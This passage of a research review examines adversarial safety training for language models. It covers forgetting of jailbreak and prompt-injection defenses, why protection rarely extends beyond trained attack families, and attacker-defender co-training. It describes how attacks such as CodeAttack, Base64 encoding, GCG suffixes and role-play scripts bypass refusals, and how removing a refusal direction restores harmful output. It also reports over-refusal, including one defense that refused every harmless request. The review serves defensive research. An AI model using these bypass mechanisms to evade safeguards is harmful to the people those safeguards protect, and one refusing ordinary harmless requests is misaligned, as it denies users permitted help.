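| COPA | 0.035 | +0.028 | 0.850 |
| COPA with uniform replay | 0.163 | +0.003 | 0.600 |
| COPA with DPO | 0.335 | −0.231 | 0.626 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.104 | Negative | – |
| DataSentinel | 0.132 | Negative | – |
| SecAlign | 0.221 | Negative | – |

COPA's backward transfer is 0.119 higher than that of the strongest of the three other defenses, which scores about −0.091. Backward transfer compares each defense with its own earlier scores, so a defense that merely improved less than COPA would still score zero or above. On this measure, the baselines forgot. Sood and colleagues blame the baselines' poor results on their being static, but this can't explain the negative values, because a defense that never changed would score zero, apart from any randomness in the test. They also say that they gave every baseline the same opportunity to adapt to each new variant.

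The baselines may also have suffered more general damage. Accuracy on GPQA, a four-choice science test, fell as low as 0.136 for one of them, compared with 0.300 for the undefended model and 0.25 for guessing. That defense may have blocked or garbled answers to the science questions. COPA scored 0.310, so it did not keep its old defenses by refusing everything.

The DPO result is better evidence of forgetting because the comparison changes only the training algorithm. The model trained with DPO lost an average of 23 percentage points of resistance to earlier variants even with replay, so replay alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. The model trained with GRPO and uniform replay lost none on average, which means the choice of algorithm affected backward transfer far more than the choice of examples to replay.

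Sood and colleagues did not test COPA without replay, so their results don't show how much replay contributes. GRPO might keep the old defenses without replay, since its updates shrink once the model handles a new variant reliably. DPO's updates don't shrink in this way, because it keeps learning from its fixed pairs regardless of what the model now writes.

Favoring the hardest examples raised average performance from 0.600 under uniform replay to 0.850. Sood and colleagues attribute the lower score to a pronounced loss of resistance partway through the sequence. Backward transfer compares only two moments for each variant, so it misses such a loss if the model recovers by the end. Uniform replay's backward transfer of +0.003 is therefore compatible with considerable forgetting along the way.

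COPA's backward transfer was highest on Llama, at +0.028, which is a slight improvement. It was lower on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with a minimum of −0.052, which is slight forgetting. The difference may not mean much without repeated runs.

The tests used fixed benchmark prompts, separate from the training prompts. They show whether the model still resists familiar kinds of wording, but not whether an attacker could make an old variant work again by adapting it. The nine variants also come from one benchmark and may have much in common, so training against one may help the model resist others. Training against suffixes, then rewrites, then long conversations could produce more forgetting.

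COPA also appears to have good coverage, based on the same kind of evidence. Attack success rates against it stayed below 6% on the six held-out variants, other handwritten injections, and injections optimized with gradients. The optimized injections succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model and 25% against SecAlign. However, the threat model assumes that the attacker has no access to the defended model's weights and writes attacks using a substitute model.

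### Retraining on all the attacks so far

A developer can also restart from the original model in each round of training, instead of continuing from the latest one. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* to reduce forgetting, starting from a model with circuit breakers. In each of two rounds, an attacker model searched for jailbreaks that worked on the current defender. The researchers then trained the original model to refuse all the successful attacks collected so far, and mixed ordinary conversations into the training data.

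Six known kinds of jailbreak succeeded 15.0% of the time on average against the original model, 0.2% after the first round of training and 0.0% after the second. Most of the initial 15.0% came from one attack, which disguises requests as programming tasks and succeeded 68.5% of the time.

The tests with newly generated jailbreaks are harder to pass because a harmful goal counts as achieved if any of eight attempts works. After training, the first-round attacker achieved 73% of its goals against the original model but 4% against the first retrained defender. Further training raised the attacker's success rate against that defender to 9%. The improved attacker's success rate against the second retrained defender was 7%.

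These results show that a model can retain old defenses when its developers retrain it on everything. They do not show how much forgetting the restart prevented, because Wang, Qin and colleagues did not report results for a defender trained on the same attacks in sequence. They also tested the final defender against only the newest attacker. Testing it against a saved copy of the first attacker would show whether an old method could produce new attacks that succeed.

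### Separate guards that learn from new attacks

Developers can leave the chatbot unchanged and update a guard, a separate system that screens prompts before they reach the chatbot. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 137 million parameters. The guard classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and updates itself when a prompt looks unfamiliar.

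The guard treats a prompt as unfamiliar if its activations are further than a set threshold from both the average for known safe prompts and the average for known unsafe ones, adjusting for how much activations normally vary. In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, this method found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

Yang and colleagues fed the guard about 50 of the detected jailbreaks of each type, one at a time, and held back 50 more for testing. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Yang and colleagues started the guard from the same checkpoint for each type, so these runs could not show whether learning to detect one type made it worse at detecting another.

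Yang and colleagues use "forgetting" to mean a loss of accuracy on the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them plainly worded harmful requests and 314 safe. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts the guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The median score was 85% after the updates, and the score varied by no more than 0.4% during them. This check is useful, but it does not include earlier jailbreaks.

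Yang and colleagues trained one guard on all ten types of jailbreak in sequence. It caught 100% of the test jailbreaks of every type. When training on each type stopped as soon as the guard reached 95%, it caught 98% on average. They conclude that the guard retains what it learned about previous attacks. But they tested it on each type after the updates for that type, not at the end of the sequence, so these results would not show forgetting.

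A guard can also reach a perfect detection rate by blocking everything. When Yang and colleagues updated all of the guard's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, it caught every jailbreak, and its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 0.80 for all ten jailbreak types. If "unsafe" is the positive class, a guard that labeled all 954 prompts unsafe would score 0.803. Full fine-tuning on only jailbreaks may therefore have taught the guard to reject nearly everything. The LoRA version scored higher, at 0.852, but Yang and colleagues give no F1 score for the guard trained in sequence.

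In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a guard that learns without changing a model's weights. The guard is a set of written rules that GPT-4o-mini applies to each incoming prompt. An automated attacker makes up to 30 attempts per request to find jailbreaks that get past the rules and produce harmful answers from Qwen2 7B, the protected chatbot. GPT-4o-mini then studies the successful jailbreaks and adds more general rules. The new rules are also tested on three harmless prompts for each harmful one, to check that they do not block too much.

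Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests on which the guard withstood a fresh attack rose from 0% to 45%. Successful attacks took 1.5 attempts on average at the start and about 11 at the end. Huang and colleagues also replayed each round's successful jailbreaks against later versions of the guard. Later versions blocked more of them, including those from the first round, and false alarms remained rare.

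In RvB, therefore, both the replayed jailbreaks and fresh ones found by running the same attack method again succeeded less often. The guard did not forget, but it was still not strong, since more than half of the fresh attacks succeeded in the last round.

Neither guard provides much evidence about retrained chatbots. RvB keeps its old rules when it adds new ones, so an old defense could fail only if rules conflicted or GPT-4o-mini didn't apply a rule from a long list. Training a chatbot, by contrast, changes weights that it also uses for everything else. Training AdaptiveGuard also changes weights, but the guard only chooses between two labels, and its mistakes can't damage the chatbot's ability to answer questions.

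### Forgetting in image classifiers

Researchers have studied forgetting more directly in image classifiers. Standard adversarial training already resembles a sequence of tasks, because the attacker generates new images against a network that keeps changing. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, divided this training into five stages. At each stage they saved the attacked images that the network classified correctly. When they tested the final network on the saved images, it misclassified about 9% to 24% of them, depending on the dataset and how much the attack could change each image.

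This measure overstates the loss. The network classified every saved image correctly at the start, so its result on each one could only stay the same or get worse. If a network's mistakes moved from one set of images to another while its overall accuracy stayed the same, the measure would still show forgetting.

The effect was much larger in a second experiment. Wang and Ding trained a network on the saved sets of attacked images one after another, without returning to earlier sets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, accuracy on the first set fell from 93.3% to 42.2% by the end.

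Replaying stored examples did little against newly generated attacks. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 47.7% accuracy against a strong combination of these attacks, and four replay methods, with room for 500,000 stored examples, gave between 47.1% and 48.1%. Keeping the network's outputs close to those of its earlier versions worked better, and Wang and Ding's own method of this kind reached 51.6%. Training an updated network on old attack images may do little because the images no longer target its weaknesses. If the same holds for language models, a buffer of old jailbreaks could preserve resistance to those texts but do little against new jailbreaks produced by the same method.

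The analogy fails in an important way, though, because all five stages used the same attack method with the same limit on changes to the image, so the study shows forgetting within an attack family, not across families. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, come closer to showing forgetting across families. They found that simply fine-tuning an image classifier on a new type of attack reduced its robustness to previous types. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) likewise found that models given standard adversarial training on sequences of two and three different attacks lost robustness to the earlier ones.

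Language models might still forget less than these networks do. An image classifier has to give a different answer for each kind of object, whereas almost every jailbreak calls for some form of refusal, so training on a later family of jailbreaks also reinforces the response that earlier ones required. This overlap could also hide forgetting, since a model that refuses more often in general will resist old attacks even if it no longer recognizes them. Sequential tests on jailbreaks therefore need to include harmless requests.

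### Regressions between model releases

Comparisons of older and newer commercial and open models give mixed evidence on whether defenses are lost. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer models, most clearly within a model family. *PandaGuard* (2025) found no consistent improvement in safety with release date and noted that Qwen3 models can be less safe than the older Qwen2.5.

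Mitra's Gemma results may include a regression. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for plain HarmBench requests and for the automated search.

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Search run afresh | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |

All three searches against Gemma 3 did better than any of the three against Gemma 2. With so few runs, no difference between two models could reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Mitra treats the result as suggestive. A small model judged the answers, and a larger one confirmed only 74% of its harmful verdicts in a sample.

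Even if a regression were firmly established, it would not show forgetting, because a separately trained successor may never have learned its predecessor's defenses. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that this change in architecture may have disrupted its safety training. The regression could also come from different training data, a different training recipe, or the model's greater ability to carry out the complicated instructions in a jailbreak.

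Chance differences between training runs add to the problem. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 one-billion-parameter base models, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. The three models for each set differed only in the random seed. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

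Two models built on the same base nearly always had the same weak points. Their compliance rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models whose bases came from different runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base, but in only 27% of pairs whose bases came from different runs on the same data.

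A developer who pretrained the same model again and repeated its safety training would therefore expect some old jailbreaks to start working and others to stop. Comparing two releases can't distinguish these changes from forgetting. Chang and colleagues' results are more encouraging for experiments that keep updating a single model, because models that shared a base had very similar weak points. A large change in a model's weak points after further training therefore probably reflects the content of that training.

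### Forgetting or missing coverage?

The evidence for missing coverage is much stronger. Language models trained against some attacks have repeatedly shown much weaker resistance to others, for jailbreaks, as with R2D2, and for prompt injection, as with Meta SecAlign.

The clearest evidence of forgetting in a language model comes from the DPO version of COPA, which lost 23 points of resistance on average. That result covers only prompt injection, and the tests used fixed prompts and related attack variants from one benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training made Llama 3 more vulnerable to PAIR, a jailbreak attack. This hints at a similar loss, but that training had no earlier stage against PAIR. The image experiments make forgetting across attack families plausible in language models, but they don't show how large it would be.

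Sequential forgetting is also easier to fix than attack-family overfitting. A developer with enough compute can avoid forgetting by keeping every known attack and retraining the original model on all of them, as Wang, Qin and colleagues did. This retraining does not help with attack families that nobody has collected yet.

A better test of forgetting would be to train one chatbot on several distinct families of jailbreak in turn, with and without replay. After each round, researchers would rerun every attack method against the updated model and measure how often it refuses harmless requests. They would also include a control run on harmless data. COPA lacks one, so even the 23-point loss under DPO could come partly from further training of any kind.

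## Why does protection often stop at the attacks used in training?

Researchers have offered several explanations, which suggest different remedies. If the training never required broader safety, developers should train on more kinds of attack. More examples that look like the old ones won't help if the model learned to recognize attacks by their appearance. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

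### The objective covers only the attacks that the trainer searches

The simplest explanation is that the min-max objective rewards safety only on attacks that the trainer's search can find. The search may also cover less than the trainer intended, since attacker models tend to settle on a few strategies. If this is right, protection should cover roughly the attacks that the search covered, and adding an attack family to the search should extend protection to that family.

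Image classifiers trained against one kind of attack can also remain vulnerable to others. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a network on small color photographs against attacks that could change every pixel by a small amount. The network kept 50.7% accuracy against those attacks but only 16.0% against attacks that limit the total change but can alter a few pixels a lot. Training against both kinds and a third raised accuracy against the second kind to 53.0%.

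Even then, the attacks searched during training can leave out combinations. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network against both pixel noise and small rotations and shifts of the image. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of attack for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix weaker versions of the two.

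The objective explains why protection against other attack families isn't guaranteed, but not why it sometimes spreads well beyond the training attacks or which families a model will resist. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. The success rate fell from 47.0% to 4.7% for PAIR and from 65.5% to 3.7% for PAP's persuasion rewrites, although the trainers had not searched for either attack. They describe their test attacks as static, so newly searched ones might succeed more often. Obidov and colleagues got about as much protection from training on plain requests as from training on three kinds of prompt.

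### Learning what an attack looks like

A model may learn to refuse prompts that contain strange text or a role-play script without getting better at recognizing the harmful request inside them. It would then refuse harmless requests that look similar and comply with harmful ones that don't. R2D2's behavior is consistent with the second prediction, since it refused contextual requests more often when they carried an optimized suffix.

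Claude v1.3, an older model, resisted a type of attack it may have been trained to refuse but was vulnerable to others. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested it and GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests with about 30 jailbreak methods. One popular role-play script worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Claude also refused a harmless control request inside the role-play scripts, which suggests that it was reacting to the script. But one combination of other techniques worked on 84% of the requests with Claude, and for every request at least one method worked. The evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play is indirect, and the study used only one control request.

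In image classifiers, researchers can inspect the shortcut directly. Images of handwritten digits are mostly blank pixels, and Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained on them against small changes to every pixel had learned filters that ignore any value below the attacker's limit. These filters work well against that attacker but do nothing against one who changes a few pixels by more than the limit, and the network had learned little else that would help.

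Language models can also copy refusals without becoming robust. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a base Llama 2 model on answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The copy refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as models with much more safety training. After 100 steps of search against each model, GCG suffixes had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the copy and other models aligned only by fine-tuning, but not at all on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling 7B, which had both gone through preference optimization.

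Their study mainly concerned transfer, in which an attacker optimizes a suffix on one model and uses it on another. Across 13 open models, suffixes optimized on the source models recommended in earlier work had almost no effect on the six models aligned by preference optimization. The suffixes worked on several of the others, though not consistently.

The evidence doesn't establish that preference optimization teaches a model to recognize harm while fine-tuning teaches it to imitate refusals. When Meade and colleagues used each method to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, suffixes broke both versions equally easily. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for preference optimization to work well. Human attackers had also tested several of the robust models extensively before release, so their advantage could come from the data rather than the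 method. In results from Chua and colleagues, preference optimization gave lower attack success rates than fine-tuning on Llama, but fine-tuning did better against three of four attacks on Qwen2.5 7B. That comparison also used different data for the two methods.

Surface cues are probably not the whole explanation. R2D2 was trained on garbled suffixes but also resisted fluent handwritten templates, which look nothing like those suffixes.

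### Harmful capabilities that stay within reach

Safety training may leave a harmful capability intact and only add a tendency to refuse. Each attack family would then be another way around the refusal. If so, small changes to the model should bring the capability back, and the model should often represent a request as harmful even when it complies.

The first prediction holds up well. As Chua and colleagues recount, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Further training on only about 160 harmful examples also broke HARC, the defense that Chua and colleagues developed.

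The second prediction has some support. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared activations in Llama 2 7B Chat at several depths. Successful jailbreaks resembled harmless requests at layer 5 but had moved toward harmful ones by layer 15. The comparison used a two-dimensional projection, which discards most of the information in the activations. Chua and colleagues found that two of the three jailbreaks they studied produced activations typical of harmful answers once the model had begun to reply, when it was already complying.

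Jailbreaks are possible because the model can still produce harmful output after safety training. Training stops some jailbreaks but not others because different families of attack get around the refusal in different ways.

### Inputs that safety training never covered

Wei and colleagues gave the name mismatched generalization to a gap between two stages of training. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, including code, rare languages and encodings. Safety training uses a much smaller and more uniform dataset. A model may therefore be able to follow a request written in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. (They also described a second problem, competing objectives, in which an attack sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe.)

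If this explanation is right, some attacks should start working only when a model becomes capable enough to understand them. One of their attacks writes the request in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. It succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the input. Similarly, in tests by Chua and colleagues, CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, succeeded 35.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 68.8% against the 70B version. Greater capability does not make every attack more effective, though. The role-play script succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

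*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five attack families on seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Attacks that obscure the request had the highest overall success rate and worked at least sometimes on every model, as mismatched generalization would predict. Model size did not predict robustness, but the models came from five developers, and differences in their safety training could easily hide an effect of size over such a narrow range.

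In the fine-tuning experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the training that nearly stopped PAIR and PAP raised CodeAttack's success rate from 35.0% to 45.5%. On Qwen2.5 7B, CodeAttack's success rate rose from 41.7% to 50.5%. The rewritten prompts that PAIR and PAP produce are still requests in ordinary English, like the training data, while CodeAttack's prompts are not.

Combining techniques widens the gap. On GPT-4, Base64 and two techniques based on competing objectives succeeded 34%, 22% and 25% of the time separately, and 56% when used together. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) therefore predicts that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. A developer could not train on every combination, because their number grows too quickly.

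Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that poor generalization of safety training does not fully explain why jailbreaks transfer between models. They tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models. To compare two models, they checked how often both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their activations. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other.

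Angell and colleagues then fine-tuned one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator became more likely to work on the original. Since the imitator never saw the original's answers to harmful requests, they attribute this to a deeper flaw in how models represent their inputs. But the result is also compatible with mismatched generalization, because if two models represent text similarly, their safety training may well fail to generalize to the same inputs.

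A weakness of the explanation is that "kinds of input" has no fixed meaning. After any successful attack, a researcher can say that safety training did not cover inputs of that kind. To predict whether an attack will succeed, the researcher has to measure the coverage before running it.

### Do attack families affect a model in different ways?

Attack success rates cannot show why protection often stops at the attacks used in training. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, points out that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different defenses. Several groups have instead studied models' internals, and their results at first seem to conflict.

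Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found that different kinds of attack reduce the attention a model pays to the harmful request. They measured this attention as the model began its answer, relative to the same request without an attack. On Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed at 60 tokens throughout, so the drop did not come from adding more text. For AutoDAN templates and many-shot prompts, they blanked out parts of finished attacks and gradually restored them. Attention to the request also fell as these attacks became effective again.

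Suffix attacks also seem to depend on a particular flow of information within the model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that GCG works by passing information from the suffix to the last few tokens before the answer, and that blocking this flow stops the attack. A model could learn to resist suffixes by blocking only that flow.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about shared mechanisms, inferring that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of a prompt. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. On methods seen in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate on all five models and over 80% accurate on three. They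 then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the missing method averaged below 70% in most cases and was often worse than guessing.

The probes may instead have failed because some methods succeed far more often than others. A probe can score well by identifying the method and using its usual success rate, but this would not help with a new method, even if all methods affected the model in the same way.

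Chua and colleagues connect internal differences to what training can fix. They separated two directions in the activations, one that tracks whether the model registers harm and one that tracks whether it is about to refuse. Ordinary harmful requests activate both. In successful jailbreaks, the two signals looked like this just before the model answered:

| Attack | What it changes | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
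|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Adds a role-play persona | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Turns the request into code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

HARC trains a model to activate the two signals together. If p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations align with each direction, the main loss on a harmful request is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

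On harmful requests, the loss is zero only when both signals reach the margin m. A corresponding loss pushes both signals down on harmless requests, and similar losses apply while the model is answering. After this training, activations for DAN and PAIR moved to where those for plain harmful requests lie, while activations for CodeAttack stayed among those for harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The training data contained neither attack, so the difference can't be due to training on one of them. Training on plain requests seems to protect against attacks that leave at least one of the two signals active.

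These findings can fit together. The three attacks that Hu and colleagues studied all leave the harmful request intact and surround it with other text, so they may well share a mechanism. PAIR and CodeAttack change the request itself. This difference is consistent with R2D2's much better results against templates than against PAIR. It is harder to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that all these kinds of attack weaken a single "refusal feature", though that feature may have mixed the two signals that Chua and colleagues separate.

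### What does it cost to resist several families?

A model might also be unable to resist every family at once without giving something up. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this can happen in a simple classification problem. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

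Each weak feature is a poor predictor of the label because η is small, but many of them together are informative. One attacker can shift every feature by 2η, which makes all the weak features point to the wrong label but barely affects x₀. Another can make changes that add up to 2, which is enough to reverse x₀ but barely changes the sum of the weak features. A classifier that relies on x₀ resists the first attacker, and one that relies on the weak features resists the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attackers, is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

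Results on real images are less extreme. On the color photographs, the best specialist network tested for one kind of perturbation kept 71.0% accuracy against it, and the best for the other kind kept 66.2%. A network trained on both could therefore be expected to reach at most 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more damaging kind for each image, and it reached 61.1%.

Part of this drop in accuracy comes from poor optimization. Earlier methods ran a separate search for each kind of perturbation. Maini and colleagues ran one search that tries a step of every kind and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Against an attacker with three kinds of perturbation, their network was 47.0% accurate, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier method. Against small changes to every pixel, it was 2.7 points less accurate than the specialist, compared with 8.2 points for the earlier method.

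Studies of language models have also found a drawback, but it mostly appears as over-refusal. The table gives results from Chua and colleagues in percent. Attack success is the average over PAIR, PAP, DeepInception and CodeAttack, and over-refusal is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model refused. RepBend is an earlier method that changes a model's activations on harmful text.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen2.5 7B: over-refusal |
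|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Preference optimization | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| HARC with preference optimization | 1.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 |

RepBend resisted every attack on Qwen by refusing everything. HARC reduced both attack success and over-refusal on both models, so a model can become much better protected against several attack families without refusing more harmless requests. Training on more varied attacks doesn't have to increase over-refusal either. Obidov and colleagues measured over-refusal of 10.1% after training on three kinds of prompt and 10.3% after training on plain requests alone.

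Extending protection further may still worsen other results. Adding preference optimization to HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate on Llama from 29.0% to 6.0%, but refusals on a second test of over-refusal rose from 8.1% to 19.5%. On Qwen, it lowered CodeAttack's success rate from 34.0% to 19.0% but raised PAIR's from 14.0% to 35.0%. The Qwen result resembles the trade-off between perturbation types in image classifiers, but it comes from one training run, and the addition changed the training method and data rather than adding an attack family.

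Attack families may still conflict less in language models than in image classifiers, because refusal is the right response to nearly all jailbreaks. It is harder to keep the model answering harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the role of the objective by training one copy of a model against each attack family and another on the plain requests alone, a control that R2D2 lacked. They could then run every attack from scratch against every copy. If the objective explains everything, each copy should resist attacks better than the plain-request copy only for the family it was trained against. If protection extends to other families, the results would show which families share a weakness, and researchers could check whether the internal signals had predicted it.

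A trainer could test whether a model relies on surface cues by putting harmless requests into the attack formats used in training and rewarding helpful answers to them. The format would then no longer indicate when to refuse. If resistance to held-out attack families improved, the model had probably been relying on the format.

Testing a model pretrained without the relevant harmful material would help isolate the role of retained capabilities. Such a model should be unable to give a useful harmful answer under any attack, so the useful measurement is how often it tries. If it tries to comply with held-out attacks as often as an ordinary model does, its protection is narrow because of its refusal training rather than what it knows.

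To test mismatched generalization, researchers would need to control what the model can read. They could teach copies of a model an invented cipher to different levels of fluency, without including any safety examples in the cipher. If this explanation is right, attacks written in the cipher should work better on the more fluent copies. Training them to refuse harmful requests in that cipher should then stop those attacks but do little against attacks in a second cipher that they know equally well.

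Comparing specialists, each trained on one attack family, with a jointly trained model at several sizes would help explain why training on many families can weaken protection against each one, provided over-refusal is held equal. If limited capacity causes the gap, it should shrink as models grow. If poor optimization is the cause, a better search during training should close the gap without a larger model, as it mostly did in image classifiers for small changes to every pixel.

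## What happens when an attacker model and a defender model are trained together?

In most of the experiments so far, the training attacks came from a fixed collection or a fixed search method. Co-training replaces these with a second language model that learns to attack. Each time the defender learns to resist one attack, the attacker is rewarded for finding another, so training could cover far more attacks than a developer would think to include. Co-training can fail if the two models keep cycling through the same attacks and defenses, or if the attacker settles on a few attacks.

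### The training loop

A round of co-training usually has five steps:

1. The attacker receives a harmful request and writes one or more attacks based on it.
2. The defender answers each attack.
3. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether each answer is harmful.
4. The trainer updates the attacker to make successful attacks more likely.
5. The trainer updates the defender to make safe answers to those attacks more likely.

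Some methods switch between training the attacker and training the defender every few updates, while others finish training the attacker before updating the defender. In self-play, one model learns both roles.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe the loop as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

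$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1, with higher scores for better answers. The defender provably answers every prompt safely if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt scored below that average, the attacker would gain by sending only that prompt, so no prompt can score below zero.

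The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one is hard in practice. It also defines "safe" as safe according to the reward model, and it assumes the attacker can send any prompt.

### A game that goes in circles

An invented game shows how co-training can fail to converge. The attacker has two attacks, and the defender has three strategies. The table gives the attack success rates.

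| | Attack A | Attack B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| D2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| D3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Suppose each side responds only to the other's latest move, and the attacker starts with A.

| Round | Attack | Defender's best response | Success of this attack afterwards | Success of the other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | B | D2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
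| 3 | A | D1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The defender never adopts D3, because D3 is slightly worse than D1 against A and slightly worse than D2 against B. If the defender instead trains on an equal mix of both attacks, it picks D3, since 0.2 is below 0.45.

D3 remains the best choice in an unequal mix as long as each attack makes up at least a seventh of it. If A makes up a share p of the training attacks, D1's average is 0.1p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 − 0.7p, which is below 0.2 only if p is greater than 6/7. By symmetry, the same threshold applies to the other attack.

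Narrowing can break this condition. If the attacker writes A 90% of the time, D1's average is 0.17 and training favors D1 over D3. An attacker that can still write B will then switch to it, but if the attacker no longer produces B, the defender stays at D1. Training then appears to have converged, with an attack success rate of about 0.1, although B's success rate would be 0.8.

### Co-training compared with training on fixed attacks

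In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, and each role reasons privately before it writes. The attacker rewrites 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. The defender earns reward for refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

For comparison, they trained the same models with reinforcement learning on a static set of attacks. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5 14B. The first four columns show how often jailbreak prompts from four benchmarks succeeded. AlpacaEval measures how often the model's answers to ordinary instructions beat those of GPT-4o. "Chat examples" are ordinary conversations mixed into training to preserve the quality of the model's answers.

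| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Co-training | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, chat examples | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 96.9 | 35.5 |
| Co-training, chat examples | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.3 | 38.1 |

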